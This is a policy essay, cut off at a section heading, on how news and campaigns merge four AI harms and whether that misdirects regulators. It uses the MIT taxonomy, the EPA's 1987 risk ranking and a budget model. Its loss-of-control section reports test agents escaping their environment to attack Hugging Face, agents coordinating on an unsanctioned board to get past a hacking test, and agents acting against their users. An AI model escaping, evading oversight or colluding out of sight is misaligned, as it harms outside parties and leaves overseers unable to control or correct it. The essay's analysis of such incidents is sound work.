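# Merging Distinct AI Harms in Public Debate and Its Effect on Regulatory Priorities

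## Four kinds of AI harm and what each asks of a regulator

Artificial intelligence can harm people in several ways that have little in common. A criminal can use a language model to help break into a hospital's network. An employer can stop hiring junior staff because software now does their work. A political operative can circulate a forged recording of a candidate. An AI system can take actions that its operators never asked for. Journalists, campaigners and politicians often speak of these harms as one "AI threat". Merging harms means treating several of them as one threat in a statement, a poll question, a hearing or a law. It is an open question whether merging leads lawmakers to direct attention and public money to the wrong places. Answering it requires separating the harms and asking what a regulator could do about each.

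The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a typical example of a statement that merges different harms. Its signatories want governments to agree on limits AI must not cross. They warned of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, "national and international security concerns", mass unemployment, human rights violations and growing difficulty in keeping meaningful human control over AI. That passage does not name cyberattacks, though SpaceDaily reported that the campaigners counted them among the uses a red line might forbid. In the press release that launched the statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers asked for the same remedy for the whole list, an international agreement by the end of 2026. Such an agreement might stop a government from giving AI command of nuclear weapons, but it would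 do little for a junior programmer who cannot find a first job.

Four harms recur in texts of this kind:

- An **AI-assisted cyberattack** is an intrusion into a computer system, or a disruption of one, in which the attacker uses AI for some or all of the work.
- **Job loss** is a fall in employment or hiring that follows when employers use AI for work that people did.
- **Misinformation** is false content that people or systems spread by mistake, and **disinformation** is false content that people spread to deceive.
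- **Loss of control** is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop.

### The MIT taxonomy

Part of the confusion comes from inconsistent vocabulary. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and found that writers use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. "Privacy" can mean that a model does not leak its training data, or that a citizen is free from government surveillance. The repository sorts each risk in two ways. Its Causal Taxonomy separates risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. Its Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into 24 subdomains within seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation;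 malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The four harms fall into four of these domains, but not one to each. AI-assisted cyberattacks come under malicious actors, in the same subdomain as weapons and mass harm. Disinformation is in that domain too, alongside fraud, while misinformation has its own domain. Job loss has no separate subdomain and falls under "increased inequality and decline in employment quality". Loss of control corresponds most closely to "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The subdomain "loss of human agency and autonomy" has a more similar name, but it concerns people who hand their own decisions to software.

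None of the four kinds of harm falls squarely within discrimination, privacy or human-computer interaction. A debate that kept the four apart would still leave out the harm done by a hiring tool that rejects qualified women or a chatbot on which a teenager comes to depend. Because the 24 subdomains cover this wider range of harms, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) also uses them to compare federal documents with expert opinion.

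*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three broader categories, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' short summary of the report, also titled *International AI safety report 2026*, gives cyberattacks as an example of malicious use, misleading information as an example of malfunctions and labour market risks as an example of systemic risks.

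### AI-assisted cyberattacks

An attacker asks a model to find a software flaw, write code that exploits it, or compose a message that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The attacker then uses the result against a target, which loses data, money or the use of its systems. The attackers are criminals and state-backed groups, and the harm reaches the target's customers or patients as well as the target. All this can happen within hours or days.

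Bengio and colleagues found more evidence of AI in real attacks than a year earlier, mostly from security analyses by AI companies. In one of the best-documented cases, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude coding tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Such reports are good evidence that attackers use AI, but weak evidence of how much extra damage they do with it. They also miss people who run downloaded models on their own machines, because companies can monitor only their own customers. Computer Weekly, summarising the same international report, noted that a lack of systematic data makes malicious use hard to assess.

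Existing instruments suit this harm. Security standards make targets harder to break into, and policing deters and catches attackers, whatever tools they use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already makes unauthorised access a crime, which the FBI investigates and the Justice Department prosecutes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws, but it mostly advises private companies. If AI increases the number of attacks, the government will probably lack staff and enforceable standards more than legal authority.

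### Job loss

A firm breaks no law when it decides that software can do its trainees' work. The harm builds over months and years as many employers make the same decision. It may first show up as jobs that are never advertised, which makes it easy to miss. New entrants to office work seem to be affected first.

The best-known measurement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by Stanford researchers that Senator Bernie Sanders cited in a speech in the Congressional Record (2026) for 25 February. It found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. The decline is relative to other workers, so it does not mean that total employment fell, and such a comparison cannot easily rule out other causes, such as firms correcting for earlier over-hiring. In the same speech Sanders quoted a report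 he had released as the senior minority member of the Senate's labour committee, which projected that automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. That projection deserves much less confidence than the measured decline. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report, said that overall employment may not fall, but that demand for entry-level staff in creative professions is declining.

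A regulator can do little about job loss by changing the AI model. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, based on a survey of 272 experts, similarly concluded that guardrails on models may not be enough to address structural problems, including the replacement of human labour, and that labour protections and competition policy may also be needed. The first step is better labour statistics, because a government cannot direct help to workers without knowing which ones are losing out. Unemployment insurance and retraining follow. The Department of Labor has authority over all three. It collects the data through its Bureau of Labor Statistics, oversees the unemployment insurance that states run, and funds training. It has no general power to stop an employer from replacing a worker with software.

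### Misinformation and disinformation

False content harms people in two ways. A chatbot gives a wrong answer about, say, a drug dose, and the user acts on it. Or someone uses AI to forge a voice, an image or an article and publishes it where others will pass it on. Developers and careless users cause the first harm, and deliberate deceivers cause the second. Unlike a cyberattack, both do harm only if someone believes the content. A forged recording can do its damage in an afternoon, while a general loss of trust in recordings would take years to develop.

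In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Bengio and colleagues also reported that AI-written content can match human writing in persuasion experiments. This kind of harm certainly exists, but its size is mostly unknown. Neither finding shows how many voters or patients have changed their behaviour because of AI falsehoods.

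In the United States, several federal agencies each regulate some kinds of false content. The Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive business practices, including scams. The Federal Communications Commission applies its robocall rules to AI-generated voices, and the Federal Election Commission enforces a narrow ban on candidates and their agents fraudulently posing as their opponents. No federal body has general authority over false political speech, and the First Amendment would block most attempts to create one. Rules for online platforms face the same obstacle. In March, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) attacked the White House's AI framework as "worse than silent" on the subject. Honest errors by chatbots are closer to consumer protection and product liability than to election law.

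### Loss of control

A company gives an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) a goal and access to tools. The agent pursues the goal in a way its operators did not intend and gets past the safeguards meant to stop it. In a small case the operators notice and shut it down, but in the extreme case they cannot. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the abilities that would make the extreme case possible: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. The immediate cause is the system's behaviour, but developers choose its training, permissions and monitoring. The victims may be people with no connection to the developer, and in the worst scenarios everyone.

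In the most serious documented incident, in July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, which lasted six days. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) added that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while working out how to get past a hacking test. The behaviour was not unique to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR's May study of internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI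 had already documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

These incidents fall short of the full definition of loss of control, because people did eventually stop the agents. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), an ABC News story, also reports that testers had intentionally removed safeguards in the publicly disclosed cyberattacks. The evidence for small failures is strong, but experts in the story disagreed about the probability of a catastrophic one. Peter Slattery of MIT gave some credence to AI escaping human oversight and doing mass harm, but stressed the uncertainty. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon saw no plausible path to it, partly because chips and good data are scarce.

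Testing, incident reporting and limits on development fit this harm because they act on the model and its maker. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous ability. Incident reporting helps only if someone investigates, and METR wants investigations to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. The most drastic proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

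No federal body has binding authority over this harm. The nearest thing is a pre-release review, under Executive Order 14409, of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, describes that review as voluntary.

| | AI-assisted cyberattack | Job loss | Misinformation and disinformation | Loss of control |
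|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIT subdomain** | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | False or misleading information; disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
| **Path to injury** | Attacker uses AI to break into a system | Employer uses AI in place of staff or new hires | AI produces false content, and people believe it | AI agent acts outside its instructions and evades checks |
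| **Who causes it** | Criminals, state-backed groups | Employers, lawfully | Developers and users by mistake; deceivers on purpose | The AI system, given its developer's choices |
| **Who suffers** | Targets and their customers | Workers, first the young | Users, voters, fraud victims | Outsiders; at worst, everyone |
| **Speed** | Hours to days | Months to years | Hours for a forgery, years for lost trust | Days in known cases; otherwise unknown |
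| **Case or measurement** | Intrusions with Anthropic's coding tool, 2025 | 16% relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs | Imitation of Marco Rubio, 2025 | Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 |
| **Certainty** | Use: high. Added damage: low | Early effect: moderate. Mass unemployment: low | Existence: high. Scale: low | Small failures: high. Catastrophe: disputed |
| **Instruments** | Security standards, policing | Labour statistics, insurance, retraining | Platform, election, fraud and consumer law | Testing, incident reporting, limits on development |
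| **US federal body** | FBI, Justice Department; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Department of Labor | Trade, communications and election commissions, each for a part | None with binding power |

### Where the harms overlap

The attack on Hugging Face belongs in two columns of this table because it was an intrusion into a company's computers and AI agents carried it out against their operators' wishes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* allows for such cases. Its taxonomy has a subdomain for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and deception, which may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI systems or simple failure. Experts placed that subdomain among the most severe of the taxonomy's 24.

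The regulatory instruments for these harms overlap only in part. Better security at Hugging Face would have helped against any intruder, human or not. Criminal law fits less well, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally gain unauthorised access, and OpenAI's staff had apparently meant only to run a test. A rule that took effect at a model's release would have come too late, because these models were still being tested. A regulator that treated the incident as an ordinary cyberattack would probably investigate the break-in at Hugging Face and overlook how the agents got out of OpenAI.

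Intent also makes other harms hard to classify. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election produces misinformation, but the same answer becomes disinformation when a campaign worker knowingly forwards it. A cloned voice that persuades a clerk to reveal a password is part of both a fraud and a cyberattack. Slattery and colleagues put 21 per cent of the risks they coded into a residual category, because the cause given in the sources was either not clearly human or AI, or was an interaction between the two.

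Job loss overlaps least with the other three harms. Employers cause it openly, and no security standard or fraud statute addresses it. But more capable models could worsen all four harms, so a limit on development can look like an answer to all of them. Sanders argued for such a limit in June (Congressional Record, 2026), after a speech that ranged from lost jobs and deepfakes to AI beyond human control. He proposed a moratorium on new data centres until government reviews AI products before release, workers share in the gains, and the centres stop raising electricity costs or harming communities. A moratorium might slow the growth of several harms at once, but it would not provide income to laid-off workers or protect hospital networks against existing models.

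## How a merged threat could misdirect lawmakers, and how to test whether it has

Senator Sanders's moratorium is a single response to several harms with different causes and remedies. The argument against such measures depends on four steps. First, news reports and campaigns group the harms in one list or phrase. Second, the public comes to worry about AI as a whole. Third, lawmakers respond to that worry without deciding which harm they mean to reduce. Fourth, they either focus on the harm with the most vivid example or adopt measures too general to reduce any of them.

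Each link could hold or fail separately, and different evidence bears on each.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Texts join the harms** | Most texts that mention one harm also name others and offer a common remedy | Most texts deal with one harm, or list several and keep their causes and remedies apart |
| **The public forms one worry** | People fear all the harms about equally, and an article about one raises worry about the rest | People rank the harms, and worry about each follows its own news |
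| **Lawmakers answer the worry** | Sponsors justify bills by general alarm about AI and put unlike harms under one duty | Hearings and bills mostly take one harm and a remedy suited to it |
| **Effort goes to the vivid or the general** | Money follows publicity, or pays for bodies with no power over any particular harm | Money follows the harm it can avert, or follows older laws whatever the publicity |

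The hypothesis is true only if all four links hold, so it can be improbable even if each link is plausible. If each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24 per cent chance.

The second link is also in some tension with the fourth. If voters' worry were truly undivided, no harm would stand out to them, and an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face would have to focus their worry on one. But voters might tell the harms apart and fear the wrong one most. Money could then go to the wrong harm without any merging.

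The best-known complaint about distorted AI priorities is closer to this second story. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) argued that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed", and that this was probably distorting research funding and regulation. This is a version of the distraction claim, in which one harm crowds out the others, and experiments can test it directly. Thierer and Barkley work for think tanks that favour light regulation of new technology, and the paper's examples are mostly alarming essays and headlines, which show that the rhetoric exists but are poor evidence of its share of coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sampled articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and found that socioeconomic and environmental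 harms were the most common category. The sample left out most articles behind paywalls, but the finding is still evidence against the idea that extinction dominated the news. Extinction could still have been legislators' main concern.

### Agenda-setting and the first two links

Agenda-setting is the process by which coverage and events determine which problems the public and lawmakers attend to. For its founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, all of whom had not yet firmly chosen a candidate. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and sorted political news from nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters serving the town into 15 categories. The news media's emphasis on the main issues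 correlated with the voters' own at 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

These figures compare one group of voters with the combined output of all nine outlets, which makes the correlation look stronger. For major stories in *Time* or *Newsweek* alone, it was only 0.30. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting. Voters and editors might have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been following their readers' interests. They answered the first objection by arguing that few voters see a presidential campaign except through the media. That reply works better for some AI harms than for others. A programmer can see hiring dwindle in her own office, but almost nobody sees an AI agent escape its test environment at first hand. Later comparisons in other places and periods have mostly found correlations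 of 0.5 or more, so the general effect looks real.

The Chapel Hill study is weaker evidence about merging, because it measured how voters ranked separate issues, such as foreign policy and law and order, and did not test whether newspapers could combine several issues into one. If coverage puts "AI" on the public's list, one reader may be thinking of jobs and another of hackers. There is some reason to expect this in the United States, where Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use and left-leaning outlets to socioeconomic and environmental harm. If both readers told a pollster that they worry about AI, the pollster would record the same worry for each.

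### Cascades and cycles

An explanation of how one vivid case can take over a debate comes from Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. It starts from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event likelier if they can easily call an example to mind. Kuran and Sunstein described two social processes that feed it:

- In an **informational cascade**, people who know little about a risk take other people's apparent belief as evidence.
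- In a **reputational cascade**, people repeat the dominant view, whatever they privately think, to win approval or avoid censure.

Each public expression of alarm makes the risk easier to recall, which makes the next expression more likely. Kuran and Sunstein called this process an availability cascade, and activists who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

In AI policy, the reputational half of a cascade affects lawmakers most. A senator who doubts that a bill will reduce any harm may still fear the damage to their reputation from looking unconcerned after a frightening incident. Evidence of a cascade would be concern that keeps growing after an incident although no new facts have come out. That is difficult to establish when new incidents arrive every few weeks, as they have in 2026. A cascade also would not prove misallocation, since Kuran and Sunstein stressed that such campaigns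 often do good by drawing attention to problems the public has long neglected, and some AI harms may well be among them.

Their main examples also concern particular hazards. One is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, which they counted among costly errors of judgement about risk. The merging hypothesis also requires alarm about one hazard to spread to a different one, as when a campaigner cites a cloned-voice fraud as proof that AI is escaping human control. The theory allows for this, but their cases do not show it.

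Timing also matters because public interest in a problem changes. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes public interest in a domestic problem as a five-stage cycle. At first, the problem exists without much notice. The public then discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm, realises what progress would cost, and gradually loses interest. In the final stage, the problem still gets more attention on average than before its discovery.

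Downs based the cycle on his own perception of the ecology debate. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested whether government activity followed a similar pattern. It coded 2,071 events, such as creations, replacements and closures of US federal organisations, between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. In five areas, including defence and welfare, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. The measure is crude, since it groups events by decade and a reorganisation need not change a policy. But the results suggest that what lawmakers set up during an alarm tends to outlast it. If they gave a new AI agency the wrong priorities, the mistake could persist for decades.

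### The Environmental Protection Agency's ranking of 1987

The closest precedent for testing the last two links comes from environmental policy. In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), commissioned a comparison of the risks from the problems his agency might address, which EPA published as *Unfinished Business* (1987). *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern 1987) describes how the comparison worked. Morgenstern ran the office that produced the study, but the account is fairly candid.

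About 75 career managers and experts spent about nine months on 31 problems, ranging from radon in homes to global warming. Four work groups covered cancer, other illness, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as haze and damage to materials. Each group ranked the problems for its own type of risk, and nobody tried to combine the four rankings. They assessed the risk that remained with existing controls in place. They used judgement when data were lacking, which happened more often than they had expected. For hazardous air pollutants, for instance, they had reasonably good data on about 30 chemicals out of hundreds or even thousands.

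No problem came out high on all four types of risk, or low on all four. But the rankings matched the agency's priorities poorly. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, also set them beside Roper polls from 1984 to 1986 in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). The polls covered 15 environmental risks. Some of the sharpest contrasts were these:

| Problem | Staff's ranking of risk | Public's ranking, out of 15 | EPA's effort |
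|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous waste sites** | Medium to low | 1st | High |
| **Workers' exposure to chemicals** | High for health | 6th | Low |
| **Indoor air pollution** | High for health | 10th | Low |
| **Chemicals in consumer products** | High for health | 11th | Low |
| **Global warming** | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | 15th | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that, overall, the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than they followed the staff's estimates of risk. The two accounts from 1987 differ on accidental releases of toxic chemicals, which Morgenstern listed among the high risks that got little effort and Allen put in the medium-to-low group.

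Morgenstern warned that the mismatch was "not necessarily inappropriate", since some risks were low because the agency had worked hard on them, and would rise again if it stopped. The staff also did not examine how far spending could reduce each risk. Morgenstern strongly suspected that shifting resources towards neglected high risks would help, reasoning that the first steps against any problem are usually the most cost-effective, but had not done the analysis.

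The public also judged risks by different criteria from the staff. In the polls Allen used, 76 per cent of people called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 16 per cent thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health. Allen thought that people also cared whether a risk was familiar, voluntary or within their control, factors the staff had deliberately left out. Part of the gap was therefore a disagreement about values, which expertise in toxicology does not settle.

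EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), an outside review by a committee of the agency's Science Advisory Board, kept the 1987 study's main finding but told the EPA to aim at the greatest opportunities for reducing risk, which may not be the problems that pose the greatest risk. GAO's *Meeting Public Expectations With Limited Resources* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, noted that the board declined to rank risks to human health at all. Advocates of cost-benefit tests for environmental rules used the 1987 study as a "cudgel", in the words of Louisiana State University's introduction to EPA's *Unfinished Business*.

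The study makes it more plausible that, in AI regulation, public alarm can pull an agency away from its own experts' ranking of risks, but it does not show that merging harms causes this. The polls listed 15 risks separately, Congress passed separate laws for separate problems, and the agency gave most laws to separate offices. The 1990 committee thought this fragmentation was much of the trouble and wanted the EPA to compare all the problems on a common scale. That comparison requires keeping the harms distinct, and merging blurs them.

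### What a wrong ranking costs

Suppose a government has 100 units of money to spend on four harms, and that spending *x* on a harm averts *a*√*x* units of it. The square root makes each extra unit of money avert less than the one before, as Morgenstern assumed for environmental programmes. Let *a* be 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four harms. A high *a* means that spending is effective against a harm, not that the harm is large, since a government may have no good way to reduce a very large one.

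The best split gives the same return on the last unit spent on each harm, because otherwise moving a unit from one harm to another would help. The return on an extra unit is *a*/(2√*x*), so equal returns require *x* to be proportional to *a*². The squares are 16, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 30, and the first harm should therefore get 16/30 of the budget, or 53.3. Other ways of spending the same 100 units do worse:

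| Way of spending 100 | Amounts, from *a* = 4 to *a* = 1 | Harm averted | Loss against best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best split** | 53.3, 30, 13.3, 3.3 | 54.8 | None |
| **Top two harms swapped** | 30, 53.3, 13.3, 3.3 | 52.9 | 3% |
| **Equal split** | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50.0 | 9% |
| **Everything on the first harm** | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 40.0 | 27% |
| **Half on general measures that avert nothing, the rest split in the best way** | 26.7, 15, 6.7, 1.7 | 38.7 | 29% |
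| **Best split in reverse order** | 3.3, 13.3, 30, 53.3 | 36.5 | 33% |
| **Everything on the last harm** | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 10.0 | 82% |

A government here loses far more by ranking the harms wrongly than by not ranking them, unless the mistake is small. It loses 9 per cent if it spends equally on each harm and a third if it ranks them backwards. A random ranking would lose about 17 per cent on average, and confusing only the top two harms would lose 3 per cent.

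In the mildest version of the hypothesis, lawmakers treat all AI harms as equally important, which does the least damage. Most of the possible damage comes through the fourth link, when a vivid case attracts money to the wrong harm or general measures achieve nothing, so an investigator should look hardest there.

The numbers depend on the assumptions. If *a* were 10 for the first harm and 1 for each of the others, an equal split would lose 36 per cent. Anyone who believes that one AI harm is much more important and tractable than the rest should therefore worry about failing to rank the harms, too. The model also assumes that money spent on one harm does not reduce the others, which is false for measures such as better security at AI companies.

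### Three requirements for a finding of misallocation

Misallocation means putting attention or money where it prevents less harm than it would elsewhere. To show that merging has caused misallocation, an investigator needs a benchmark for good allocation, evidence of a departure from it, and evidence that merging caused the departure.

Regulatory priorities should be judged by how much harm extra effort would avert. Public concern is too poor a measure of this, and ranking risks by size is only a partial substitute, as the EPA's experience showed. Nobody has good estimates of what an additional dollar spent on reducing AI harms would achieve, so investigators will probably have to use expert rankings of severity. A careful investigator would choose the ranking before looking at the budget and check whether different experts or values would change the conclusion.

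The departure from the benchmark has to be larger than the benchmark's uncertainty. The comparison also has to include spending that does not carry an AI label. The FBI's work against hackers reduces AI-assisted attacks, and unemployment insurance supports people who lose their jobs to software, so counting only programmes with "AI" in the title would make both harms look neglected. Attention and money need separate counts, because a hearing costs little and may lead to nothing. A harm that gets little new money may already have adequate funding.

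Tracing the departure to merging is the hardest part, since three other causes could produce the same pattern:

- **Lobbying** should leave its mark in the text of bills. Provisions would track what companies or campaigners had asked for, and duties would be lightest where they would cost the best-organised interests most.
- **Party politics** should show up as priorities that change with control of Congress or the White House, while the public's worries stay much the same.
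- **Existing law** should send money to the harms that already have an agency with legal powers. Cyberattacks have several such agencies and loss of control has none, so a lopsided budget could arise without any newspaper having merged anything.

The EPA's history suggests taking existing law especially seriously. GAO attributed the agency's mismatch partly to about a dozen separate statutes with different standards, which left the agency little room to move money between problems. Morgenstern added that established programmes build up supporters and data that can help justify more spending. But these causes are not fully separate from public alarm. EPA's 1990 report described the public bringing its concerns to Congress, Congress passing a law, and the agency then carrying it out. A statute that now looks like an independent cause may therefore have come from an earlier scare.

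Evidence that merging misdirected lawmakers would have to include more than a coincidence in time. It might include sponsors citing one harm to justify spending on another, or drafting a general duty after testimony that ran several harms together. It might also include allocations that shift after merged coverage rises, with no matching change in lobbying or party control. Merging would be a poor explanation for a gap between risk and spending if another legislature had the same gap even though newspapers and politicians there had kept the harms separate.

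## How news reports and campaigns join the harms

The first of the argument's four steps is the easiest to check, because anyone can count the harms a text mentions. The counts suggest that most news articles cover only one kind of harm, though the studies measure this crudely. Campaign texts join harms more often, usually as reasons for a demand that would reduce only one or two of them.

### Counts of AI harms in the news

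The most detailed count comes from Allaham and colleagues, who searched an online news database for 40 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". They were able to download 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the articles that described an effect of an AI system, summarise each negative impact in a sentence, and assign it to one of the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. The model identified 36,793 negative impacts in 12,385 articles, about three per article. The researchers checked its sorting against 300 impacts they had labelled by hand, and agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

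The impacts in one article were often of the same kind, so three impacts per article does not in itself show merging. Of the 7,983 US articles, 37.3 per cent covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1 per cent malicious use, 20.2 per cent discrimination and toxicity, 20.0 per cent system safety, 19.5 per cent misinformation, 14.4 per cent privacy and 9.2 per cent human-computer interaction. The shares add up to about 152 per cent, so the average article covered one and a half of these domains. Unless many articles fitted none, no more than about half can have covered two or more. The study did not record remedies, so it cannot show how often journalists proposed one answer to several harms.

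The differences between US outlets were larger than the differences between most countries. Allaham and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check to sort the outlets by political leaning:

| Domain | All US articles | Left outlets | Right outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Socioeconomic and environmental harm** | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| **Malicious actors and misuse** | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
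| **Discrimination and toxicity** | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| **Misinformation** | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Outlets on the left covered socioeconomic harm and malicious use almost equally, and centre-right outlets gave socioeconomic harm the most coverage of all, at 40.2 per cent. Outlets on the right stand out, but they supplied only about 6 per cent of the US articles.

Outlets also raised different concerns within the same category. Under malicious use, right-leaning outlets complained that the government was using AI to suppress conservative opinion, while left-leaning outlets complained that people could use it to spread far-right content. Very few of the left-leaning articles covered terrorists getting advice on biological weapons. Under system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbot guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI wiping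 out humanity or escaping its control. Two outlets with the same score on system safety could therefore have been warning about different things.

This study's articles stop in October 2024, almost two years before the attack on Hugging Face. A more serious limit is that the MIT domains themselves merge harms, grouping cyberattacks with disinformation and job loss with environmental damage. An article about deepfakes and hacking would count as covering one domain, so the figure of one and a half underestimates how many distinct harms an article covered. Readers also cannot tell from the 31.1 per cent how much US coverage concerned cyberattacks.

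### Newer studies

More recent papers fill only part of the gap. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analysed 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 comparison articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles stop in September 2024, although the paper appeared in October 2026. Two language models inferred the moral of each story and rated its tone. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American coverage of AI than in coverage elsewhere. The difference shrank to 5.0 points after adjusting for the more negative tone of North American stories.

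North American news was also more negative about other subjects than about AI. The estimated chance that an article had a negative tone was 33.1 per cent for AI stories and 40.8 per cent for the comparison stories. Among AI stories, coverage of politics and entertainment was more negative than coverage of healthcare, finance and computer chips. This is some evidence that the press was not uniformly alarmed about AI, at least up to 2024. However, the measure of caution combines risk, ethics, regulation and harm, and the two models agreed only weakly to moderately on which moral keywords were most common.

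Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose about 25-fold, from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025. An article could qualify by mentioning each term once, so the rise partly reflects business reporters mentioning AI more often.

Shen's study of share prices also illustrates how hard it is to separate the harms by machine. Shen used a statistical model to group the 7,787 articles into recurring topics, kept the 14 that clearly concerned AI risk, and matched them to the MIT domains by similarity of meaning. This produced a usable series for only four domains: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. There was none for system safety, which includes loss of control. The peaks in the "misinformation" series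 came mainly from stories about AI regulation, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen also noted that the socioeconomic domain mixes labour disruption, data-centre investment and environmental harm, which need not affect companies in the same direction.

Large studies of how people talk about AI are still scarce, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of public understanding of the technology. It does describe one earlier analysis that separated news narratives about existential risk from those about immediate social risks. None of these studies covers the reporting that followed the Hugging Face attack, so the best evidence for 2026 comes from individual news stories.

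### A list of "top threats"

On 15 September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned of serious danger, ABC News published a story on AI's "top threats", which ABC11 also carried. The story is useful to examine because a list has to put harms side by side.

Its opening joins the harms in three ways:

- **One threat.** The first sentence reports that executives had warned of "a grave threat posed by the technology", although the headline promises several threats.
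- **One remedy.** The same sentence mentions a single response, a slowdown in AI development, before the reader has learned what the dangers are.
- **One verdict.** The analysts "echoed some fears and downplayed others", but all accepted that AI could do substantial harm "in one way or another". A reader cannot tell from this which fears the analysts rejected.

The reporter, Max Zahn, treated the first item on the list, AI that escapes human control, much more carefully. He gave it its own mechanism, in which AI gets better at training itself, improves faster and faster, and ends up beyond its makers' control. He also quoted people on both sides, including the sceptic Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon, who thought the media hype about existential risk "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening".

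The evidence for that item, though, is a cyberattack. Zahn said the Hugging Face incident had made the concern more urgent for some analysts, and Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that vague instructions might next lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. The story reasonably connects the two harms because the incident was an example of both. An ordinary criminal's AI-assisted break-in would not have been evidence that AI is escaping control.

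The list therefore separated the harms better than the introduction did. One story cannot show how common this pattern is, but readers who saw only the headline and the first few lines would have seen the harms merged.

### Four campaign texts

Campaigners have more freedom than reporters to choose which harms to mention, and they are making a specific demand. Four well-known texts from 2023 to 2026 show how poorly the reasons given can fit the demand.

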